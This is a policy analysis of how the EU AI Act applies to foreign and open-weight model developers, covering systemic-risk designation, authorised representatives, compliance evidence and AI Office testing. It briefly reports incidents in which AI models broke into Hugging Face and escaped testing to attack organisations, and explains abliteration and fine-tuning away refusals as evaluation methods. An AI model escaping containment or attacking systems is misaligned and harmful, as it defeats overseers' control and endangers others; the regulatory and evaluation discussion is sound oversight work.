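A provider above the threshold can argue that its model should not count as a systemic-risk model. It must make this argument when it notifies the European Commission, and it bears the burden of proof. The Commission expects evidence such as benchmark results, the model's size and architecture, and the tools the model will have access to. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

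The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission accepts that this standard moves as AI improves, and it considers how far a model exceeds 10^25. Many models above that threshold now fall well behind the leaders in training computation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to exceed 10^26, and it projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The developer of the dense model at 1.2 × 10^25 could reasonably say that it used less than an eighth of Grok-3's computation.

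Moonshot would struggle to persuade the Commission that K3 is far from the frontier. Its own model card compares K3 directly with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading American models at the time, and a Fortune headline placed K3 at the level of Fable.

A provider also cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duty to reduce risk, which still applies. This makes particular sense for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

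If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the additional duties end when it tells the provider so. An open-source developer could then rely on the exemption again. The developer must notify the Commission once more if the facts change substantially or if it learns that its information was wrong, and the Commission can designate the model later.

### Designation below the threshold

Training compute is becoming a less reliable sign of capability as developers learn to train more efficiently. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the new base model performs on par with the base version of V4-Pro while activating at most a third as many parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the full V4-Pro model, with maximum reasoning, matches leading closed models on many measures. These results come from DeepSeek's own tests, but they suggest that a model could approach the frontier with far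 less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's edition of the relevant articles, includes the preamble's summary of the criteria in Annex XIII. These criteria include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's inputs and outputs, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex also lists the number of parameters, so the model's size can be one factor in the overall assessment.

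Some of these criteria fit open-weight models poorly. Annex XIII presumes a large market reach when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model. Companies can download weights and run them on their own machines without registering, so a widely used open-weight model could have few registered users. The Commission would have to rely more on capability tests, or on other signs of use such as download figures.

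When the Commission designates a model under these criteria, the duties begin once the Commission informs the provider. If a provider should have notified the Commission but did not, the Commission can still designate the model, and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, which may be months earlier. The provider also risks a fine for failing to notify.

The law is less clear about a model that has high-impact capabilities but falls below 10^25 FLOP and that the Commission has not designated. Under Article 51 it already counts as a systemic-risk model, because the computing threshold only creates a presumption. But the Commission acknowledges that only crossing a computing threshold currently triggers the duty to notify. Its developer could therefore owe the testing duties without any clear sign that it does. Fining the developer would be difficult unless the Commission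 had designated the model first.

Six months after a designation, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess it. The European Commission's *Article 52* page also sets out a duty to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. Anonymous websites have reported designations of particular models, but these reports are weak evidence without a Commission decision or an entry on the official list.

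The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks through further legislation. Raising the threshold would exempt models that have fallen behind the frontier, while adding a benchmark could bring in efficient ones. Outside experts prepared six reports on such questions for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, including one on computing thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

### Testing a model before publishing its weights

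The Commission expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, with more thorough assessments before key decisions. For an open-weight developer, the most important decision is whether to publish the weights, which cannot be undone.

The filters and monitoring that protect a hosted model are not part of its published weights, so a useful test has to examine the weights alone and consider what a skilled outsider could do with them.

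Broadly, this means testing modified copies of the model as well as the original. Testers can train a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, then measure what it can do. They can give it tools, such as the ability to run programs or search the internet, since users will do the same. They can also train it further on specialised material to see whether a weak dangerous ability becomes a strong one. If they test only the original, its refusals may hide abilities that others will uncover within days.

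The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supports the same conclusion. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to use safeguards that withstand attack, including attempts to remove them through further training, and to take account of how they release the model. Signatories must also decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report their assessment to the AI Office. A developer that has not signed can choose other methods, but if it tested only the unmodified model, it would have to explain why that was adequate.

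Reducing the risks is harder than finding them. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which protects better than teaching the model to refuse, although someone else may be able to supply the material later. A developer can also limit a specific ability, as Moonshot did with cyberattacks in the upgraded Kimi model it launched in October 2026, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). For an open-weight release, the value of such a limit would depend on how much further training it took to undo.

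A developer could also offer the model through its own servers first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later, provided the interval is long enough to learn from. Fortune was reporting on K3 by 16 July 2026, and the weights were available by 27 July. Eleven days may be enough to find obvious faults, but it leaves little time to discover how skilled attackers would use the model, or to retrain it if they succeeded.

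If tests show a serious danger that the developer cannot reduce, the developer can keep the weights private or publish a less capable model. The developer makes that judgement first, and the AI Office may see the evidence only after thousands of people have downloaded the model.

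## What does an authorised representative do, and what if none is appointed?

The AI Office needs somebody it can ask for a developer's test results. A developer outside the EU may have no staff there, so Article 54 of the AI Act requires it to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, unless its model qualifies for the open-source exemption.

### What Article 54 requires

The provider must appoint the representative by written mandate, a document setting out what the representative may do, before it places the model on the EU market. Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's definition, under which the representative can be an individual or an organisation and must have accepted the mandate. A developer could therefore choose its own European subsidiary, a specialist company or a single lawyer.

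The mandate must empower the representative to:

- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its duties under Article 53 and, for a systemic-risk model, Article 55;
- keep a copy of the documentation available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market, along with the provider's contact details;
- give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, the information needed to demonstrate compliance;
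- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model, including when another company has built it into a product.

The provider must enable the representative to do this work, which in practice means handing over documents. The mandate must also let the authorities address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider". This may be the most useful part of the article for the AI Office, which can then deliver a request inside the EU even if a provider in Beijing ignores its messages.

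It is less clear how thorough the checking must be. A representative might only have to confirm that a file of test reports exists, or it might have to judge whether the tests reflected the state of the art. The wording favours the more demanding reading, since the representative must verify that the provider has fulfilled "all obligations". Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that verification can require access to a wide range of internal documents, and Slaughter and May write that a representative's obligations go beyond acting as a mailbox. But few firms could assess a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, so most will probably just check that the paperwork is complete.

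### The duty to resign

A representative must end the mandate if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking its obligations under the Act. It must immediately tell the AI Office that it has done so and why. Because the duty also applies when the representative "has reason to consider" that there is a breach, not having read its own files is no excuse for staying on.

The notice can alert the Office to a breach it did not know about, but the resignation also removes the Office's contact in the EU. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a systemic-risk model after superficial testing. Its representative reads the file, concludes that the developer has breached Article 55, resigns and writes to the Office. The Office now has good grounds for a case but nobody in the EU who must answer its questions, while people are still downloading the model.

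Article 54 does not limit the representative's duty to resign to serious breaches or give the provider time to correct them. Read literally, it would require a representative to resign over a late summary of training data. It also sets no deadline for appointing a successor and does not specify what happens to the ten-year archive when the mandate ends. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation imposes a similar duty but also requires an agreement on transferring documents when a manufacturer changes representatives. The AI Office could partly protect itself by requesting the documentation soon after a model's release, while the mandate is still in force.

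The duty is especially awkward for a subsidiary that represents its parent company, because it would have to report its owner to the regulator. The owner could replace the subsidiary's directors before they made the report.

### Can the Commission fine the representative?

The Commission imposes fines under Article 101, which mentions providers but not their representatives, so only the developer can be fined for inadequate testing or for ignoring a request.

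Friedl writes that representatives can also face fines, citing Article 99(4)(b). But that provision concerns representatives' duties under Article 22, on high-risk AI systems, and does not refer to Article 54. Friedl's point therefore holds for a firm representing, for example, a foreign maker of recruitment software. It is hard to extend to a model developer's representative, especially since national authorities apply Article 99 and only the Commission enforces the rules for models. However, a model developer's representative might be liable under a separate paragraph of Article 99 that penalises misleading answers to national authorities.

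Other EU laws are stricter than Article 54 because they make representatives liable for a foreign company's failures. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, if a manufacturer outside the EU has not met its obligations, its representative is jointly liable for defective devices, and an injured patient can claim the full amount from either of them. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, allows authorities to hold a foreign company's legal representative liable for the company's breaches.

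The EU's new Product Liability Directive might partly fill the gap. It covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets injured people claim against the representative of a manufacturer outside the EU. No court has decided whether this extends to someone who represents the developer of a model rather than of a finished product. Even if it does, the directive compensates people for harm and would not help the Commission collect a fine.

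Limited liability makes representatives cheap and easy to find, but gives them little reason to look hard for problems. Joint liability for fines that can exceed €15 million would make them much more careful. It would probably also make most of them refuse to represent a developer unless they could assess its tests and enforce its promise to reimburse them. A Chinese company that wanted to comply might then find nobody willing to represent it.

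### Who does this work

Several specialist firms that represented foreign companies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now also offer representation under the AI Act. Prighter's *Authorised Representative for General Purpose AI Providers* (2025) lists plans for model developers from €39 to €440 a month. The firm offers to keep a model's technical documentation ready for audit and to deal with the authorities. It also offers to handle registration and any updates needed when a developer releases a new model or a model's risk classification changes.

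Even the most expensive plan costs €5,280 a year when paid monthly. That could cover administration, but hardly an independent review of a frontier model's safety tests. A large developer might negotiate a more extensive service.

Article 54 does not require a developer to announce its representative publicly. The best public evidence of an appointment is in the training content summaries that Article 53 requires, because the Commission's template has a field for the representative's name and contact details.

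MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) names Prighter GmbH as the authorised representative and Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. as the provider, but gives no address for either. Nanonoble has a Singaporean legal form, although MiniMax has its headquarters in Shanghai. If the people who tested the model work for a different company in the group, Prighter would need that company's cooperation to obtain their records.

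The American developer xAI names EDSR, with an address in Tallinn, Estonia, as its authorised representative in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). It kept the same representative when it updated the summary in August under the name SpacexAI LLC.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists the company's Irish subsidiary as the provider and marks the field for a representative as not applicable. For the Commission, this is better than a representative because the company that must meet the duties and pay any fine is in the EU. But this arrangement depends on the Irish company meeting the Act's definition of a provider, which requires that it developed the model or had it developed.

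In its technical documentation for V4, DeepSeek (2026) lists the provider as "DeepSeek AI" and names no representative. DeepSeek publishes the weights under the MIT licence, so it needs a representative only if V4 is a systemic-risk model, which is uncertain for the larger version, V4-Pro.

AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, found a public summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026). Its later count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, reached 80 summaries, including some from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance but none from Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai. A developer without a public summary may still have privately given the AI Office the name of a representative.

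### A systemic-risk developer with no representative

Suppose Moonshot had appointed no authorised representative for Kimi K3. The model's licence almost certainly fails the open-source test, so if Moonshot has placed K3 on the EU market, it must appoint one whether or not K3 is a systemic-risk model. To establish a breach, the Commission would not have to work out how much computation went into training K3.

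A failure to appoint a representative would be much easier to prove than a breach of the testing duties. Under Article 54, the Commission would need to show little more than that Moonshot had no representative with a valid mandate, whereas under Article 55, experts could argue for months about whether Moonshot's tests were adequate. The Commission could ask Moonshot to appoint a representative and could fine it if the failure was intentional or negligent.

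Friedl goes further and writes that the authorities must restrict or prohibit the model if the provider does not correct the failure. But Article 93 only says that the Commission "may" request such measures, where necessary and appropriate. Demanding that a model be withdrawn solely because its provider has not appointed a representative would probably be disproportionate. It would be easier to justify if the provider had also refused to share its test results.

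If Moonshot had no representative, the Commission could still send a request to its headquarters by email or courier, because Article 54 makes the representative an additional or alternative contact. Under the EU treaties, a decision addressed to a particular company takes effect once the Commission notifies that company.

The EU's Court of Justice held in a 1973 competition case that a decision is validly notified if it reaches the company and the company can read it, even if the company refuses to. The American company Continental Can had objected to how the Commission sent it the decision. A year earlier, the Court had rejected a complaint from the British company ICI, which the Commission had notified through a German subsidiary. ICI had plainly received the full text, since it had challenged the decision in time.

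Serving documents in China is harder because its Civil Procedure Law prohibits foreign authorities from doing so without permission. The Hague Service Convention provides an official channel, but only for civil and commercial matters, which probably do not include a regulator's demand for test results. A courier delivery could therefore be valid under EU law but irregular under Chinese law.

A data protection case shows that a regulator's letter can reach a Chinese developer quickly even when the developer has no EU representative. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes how Italy's data protection authority sent questions to two DeepSeek companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing, on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek had no EU representative under the GDPR at the time, but it replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The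 authority banned the service in Italy on 30 January.

DeepSeek's reply was unhelpful, but it proved that the questions had arrived. If a company never answers, the Commission has the harder task of showing by other means, such as a courier's receipt, that its letter reached the right company. If it cannot, the time limit for challenging a decision may never start, and the company could later dispute a fine by claiming it knew nothing about the case. Delivering the letter to a representative would avoid most of that dispute.

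If a developer appoints no representative, the AI Office could pursue that failure as a simple breach and could still open a case about the testing itself. But it would have no copy of the technical documentation in the EU and no one there with a duty to produce it. It also wouldn't get the warning that a representative must give when it resigns.

### Does the duty bind only willing companies?

One objection is that a company prepared to ignore the AI Office will also ignore Article 54. The low price of representation supports this. A representative costs a few thousand euros a year, so a large developer that has not appointed one probably believes that it is exempt, rejects the EU's authority or expects no consequences, and a lower price would not change that.

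A developer's business partners also face little pressure to check whether it has appointed a representative. Friedl points out that an importer of a high-risk AI system must ensure that the foreign provider has appointed one. The rules for models contain no equivalent, and users can download a model directly without an importer. A European company can build on K3 without asking whether Moonshot has a representative.

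But companies change their positions, as DeepSeek did under the GDPR. It appointed a representative in late May 2025, after the Italian ban and investigations in several other countries. Christakis and Raj call the GDPR's version of the duty "an important enforcement lever", but the order of events suggests that DeepSeek was responding to the ban and investigations, so the duty may be weak by itself. The appointment also had limited effect, since the Italian ban was still in force a year later.

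Customers can also put pressure on developers. In its *Terms & Policy*, MiniMax says it publishes its training summary to support customers who want to deploy its models in the EU. A European bank's legal department might well ask for a representative's name before approving a supplier, even though the Act does not require the bank to ask.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler reads the requests as showing that the Office expects providers to have appointed a representative by now. Mätzler founded Prighter and so has a commercial interest in that reading, but the Office would have little reason to give providers longer, as the duty had already applied for a year when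 the requests went out.

Article 54 is therefore most likely to affect undecided developers, especially those with European business customers to lose. Appointing a representative also makes it harder for them to quietly stop cooperating, because the representative would then have to resign and tell the Office why. A developer that earns nothing in Europe has much less reason to appoint one.

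## How far have foreign and open-weight developers complied so far?

Developers submit test reports to the AI Office in confidence, if they submit them at all, so outsiders cannot directly check whether a developer has met Article 55. They can see whether it signed the Code of Practice, whether it published a summary of its training content, and what testing its model reports describe. Occasionally they learn that the Commission has sent it questions. On this evidence, American developers have done more to comply than Chinese ones, although they did much of it late.

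### Who signed the Code of Practice

In early September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe. The list includes neither Meta nor any Chinese model developer. Meta had already declined to sign when the Commission released the first names on 1 August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

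xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. For the testing duties, this puts it in the same position as a full signatory, but it must find another way to show that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

The number of signatories has fallen since the first day, when Kroet (2025) reported 26, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI have all stayed. The total is a poor measure of testing, because a small company with no systemic-risk model can sign the whole Code without having to test whether its models can help with biological weapons.

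Mistral AI, IBM, Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs have all published the weights of some of their models and signed the code of practice, so releasing open weights does not explain why other developers have not signed. Political pressure does not explain it well either. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, yet most of the large American companies signed.

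A company that has not signed the Code may still be showing the AI Office privately how it meets its duties, so not signing is only weak evidence about its testing.

Many more organisations have signed a later code, on labelling AI-generated content. The total was about 190 by 3 August 2026, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Meta signed this one, but Chinese model developers again did not. The only Chinese signatory the article names is Lenovo, the computer maker. Signing the labelling code doesn't show whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, because the code helps companies comply with Article 50 of the Act, which requires, for example, that chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine.

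The article suggests that Chinese developers fear their government might restrict exports of their best weights if they promoted those weights heavily in Europe. It cites no developer saying this, so the claim is a guess about their motives.

### Training-data summaries

On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin (AIAL) counted the public summaries of training content, which even open-source providers exempt from some other duties must publish. Its researchers found 39 summaries, often by following one link after another, and graded 38 of them against the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice. They judged that another 20 models should have had a summary but did not, excluding older models that have until 2027 to comply.

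The average grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many companies named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. No company listed the websites it had crawled, although the template calls for them.

Even so, the number had risen quickly. In March, researchers from the same lab and the Mozilla Foundation had only five summaries to review, none from a leading developer. Their paper, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies without one. Four of the five summaries passed, and the best came from Apertus, an open Swiss model. The duty had applied since August 2025, so the main change between March and August was that the Commission would soon be able to fine developers.

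MiniMax was the only Chinese company in the August count, and a few more appeared in the lab's later one.

| Developer | Code of Practice | Training-data summary found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI | Whole Code | Yes |
| OpenAI | Whole Code | Yes, but none for GPT-5.6 Sol in August |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Yes |
| MiniMax | Not signed | Yes, by August |
| DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance | Not signed | Yes, in the later count |
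| Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai | Not signed | None |

The count may miss some documents. AIAL writes that it found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident, and a summary on an obscure page of a Chinese company's website would be at least as easy to overlook.

A summary describes training data, not safety tests. Moonshot could have tested Kimi K3 thoroughly without publishing one, and a company that tested nothing could still publish an excellent one. The count measures whether companies will do some fairly cheap public paperwork. I would be surprised if those that skip it were diligent about the much more expensive duty to test, but that is an inference I can't confirm from the count.

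### What Chinese developers publish about dangerous capabilities

The safety results that Chinese developers published in 2025 mostly measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a less important question for open-weight models.

Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, for example, describes a test of how often K2 and other open-weight models responded safely to attack prompts. Moonshot used an automated tool to write the prompts, on subjects including cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, and disguised some of them with common tricks for getting around safeguards. The report does not include a test of what K2 could do with its refusals trained away.

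DeepSeek went somewhat further in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, comparable to an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that safety improved when a separate system screened conversations for risk. Anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without that system.

Large American developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised to publish one when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In December 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, compared the published frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI had published the nearest Chinese equivalent in July 2025. The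 laboratory then tested a range of models for abilities such as cyberattack and self-replication. So China has people who can run such tests, even if its commercial developers had published little of the kind.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for December 2025 gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, but so did the American companies Meta and xAI, so the gap is not simply between the two countries. Alibaba, also Chinese, received a D-. The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a company that tests carefully but keeps the results to itself scores lower.

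All of this evidence is about a year old, and practice may have changed since then. Moonshot limited the cyberattack abilities of its upgraded Kimi model in October 2026, so it presumably had some way of measuring them. If so, it has results that the AI Office would want to see.

### How a request under Article 91 works

The Commission can ask for such results under Article 91. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs the information for its work.

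In practice, requests for information have two stages. The first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The term is familiar from EU competition law, under which the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by binding decision. Under those rules, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. Once the Commission has issued a decision, it can also fine the company for not answering.

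The AI Act appears to work in a similar way. If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the provider then risks a fine for failing to reply, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the small Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, describes the fines behind the first letters as a threat against half-true answers.

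This creates an odd incentive at the first stage, where it is legally safer to ignore a letter from the Commission than to answer it carelessly. But a company that ignores a clear question will find it harder to argue later that its breach was neither intentional nor negligent.

### The first requests

The first requests went out on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Euractiv published an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described two sets of questions.

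One set, sent to some developers of the most advanced models, covered how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. An open-weight developer could answer the first three questions much as any other company would, but it could answer the last only for use on its own servers.

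The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published their training-data summaries or had not answered informal questions. Those letters might explain why DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance appeared in the Dublin lab's later count but not in the August one, although no public evidence shows a connection.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients at the time. She said some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, so receiving one was not in itself a sign that the Commission suspected a company.

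The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models (European Commission). Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In October she also told a group of European news agencies that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that several Chinese companies had received binding requests for further information (Inside IT, 2026, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*).

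The Commission has said that it wrote to Chinese companies, but no Chinese recipient is publicly known by name, and it is unclear what the Commission asked them. It more likely sent most of them the copyright questions, since so few had published a summary. There is no public confirmation that any Chinese developer has had to answer questions about dangerous-capability tests. The word "binding" in the agency report could mean that some companies had reached the second stage, but it could equally be a loose description of any formal request.

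Mätzler had seen the first requests, and MiniMax is a client of his firm. This does not show that MiniMax received a request, because the firm has other clients.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has pursued OpenAI and Anthropic furthest because of what their models did in the summer. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

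*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and its security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied, and the Commission was assessing their answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources, who said formal investigations could open that month or in January. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers either incident, because it excludes research and testing. The sources say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. In this case, where both companies replied, the Commission took under four months to get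 from its first letters to a possible investigation.

### Why American developers answer

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all have offices in the EU and sell to customers there, so ignoring the Commission would put a large business at risk. Most Chinese model developers have much less business in Europe to lose.

This explains the broad pattern, but there are several exceptions. Meta has a large European business and still refused the Code. MiniMax published a summary before its larger Chinese competitors. The lab found no summary for Alibaba, even though Alibaba has European business at stake. Huxiu reports that Siemens, the German engineering company, is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. A customer like Siemens may have more influence over Alibaba than a first letter from the Commission.

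A developer can also answer questions without complying. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about computing power and test results. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least given the AI Office information to verify. There is no public sign that Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 is probably a systemic-risk model, has done the same.

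## Can the AI Office test a model without its developer's help?

The AI Office can test a model whose weights are public even if the developer ignores its questions. It can download the files, run the model and measure what it does. Any test of a closed model, however, depends on access that the developer controls.

### When the Office may evaluate a model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Office to evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds. The Office must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member state representatives.

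The AI Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The wording implies that the Office should ask the provider first. But a provider gains little by not answering, because the Office would then lack sufficient information and could proceed with the check.

The Office may also investigate systemic risks at EU level without sending a request first, but only for systemic-risk models. If Moonshot disputed that Kimi K3 is one, the Office could instead evaluate K3 to check compliance, or the Commission could designate K3 as a systemic-risk model before the evaluation began.

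Article 92 mentions an alert from the Scientific Panel as a typical reason to investigate systemic risks. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. Its members can download open weights, so an alert about K3 would not have to rely on Moonshot's disclosures.

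The European Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under its procedural rules of July 2026, it can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, or find others through an open call or a procurement procedure. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with any AI provider, or has had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. This could complicate the choice, since organisations that know how to test frontier models have often learned by working for the companies that build them. The model's provider can object to the choice of expert.

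The Commission can ask a provider for as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have. It can set a minimum connection speed and require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider cannot see what the testers are trying. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, as it can when a provider refuses a request for information.

### Closed and downloadable models

Even with these powers, the Commission needs the developer of a closed model to give it access. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that in the months before August 2026 the AI Office and its external evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model three months late, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

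The developer's own government can also cut off access. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its most powerful models on 12 June 2026 after an order from the US Department of Commerce, and that the suspension affected users in Europe.

Once the Office has downloaded a model, nobody can cut off its access, and the developer cannot see the tests, slow them down or supply a specially prepared version. The procedural rules deal only with access that the Commission requests from a provider and do not mention weights it obtains for itself. Article 92 does not seem to prevent the Commission from testing such weights, because the power to evaluate a model and the power to request access are in separate paragraphs. Licences rarely prevent it either, since DeepSeek's and Moonshot's would both let the Commission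 run the models. However, HunyuanImage 3.0's licence excludes the EU, so the Commission would be safer requesting access from Tencent.

Kimi K3 was effectively a closed model for its first eleven days, until Moonshot published the weights. British and American government testers who examined it during that time could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. After the weights were published, testers with enough hardware could run the model without Moonshot's servers.

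### What official tests have found

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have published detailed tests of Chinese models. CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST, which now lists it as CAISSI. Neither body has a role under the AI Act, but their work shows what the AI Office could do with the same files.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test done without the developer's help. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It checked its configuration of the model by reproducing two benchmark scores that Z.ai had published.

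In one of its tests, ExploitBench, a model must turn each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome into the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57% for its Mythos Preview.

CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks. But it never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved the same kind of work without an openly criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the biology result is evidence of weak safeguards but doesn't show that the model could help make weapons.

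UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

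How far a model trails the leading ones depends on what testers measure. CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in overall ability, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, the model was five months behind.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before its weights were released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench and from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The ExploitBench average for the American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

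| Model | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Leading American models | 76% | 28.5 |

In ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target machine. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

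These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and CAISI did not remove the refusals that Z.ai had trained into GLM-5.2. CAISI notes that anyone running the model can remove them, for example by abliteration, which means finding the internal pattern associated with refusing and deleting it from the weights. The AI Office would therefore have to test modified copies as well, which it can make without asking the developer because the weights are open.

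### How far to trust a test

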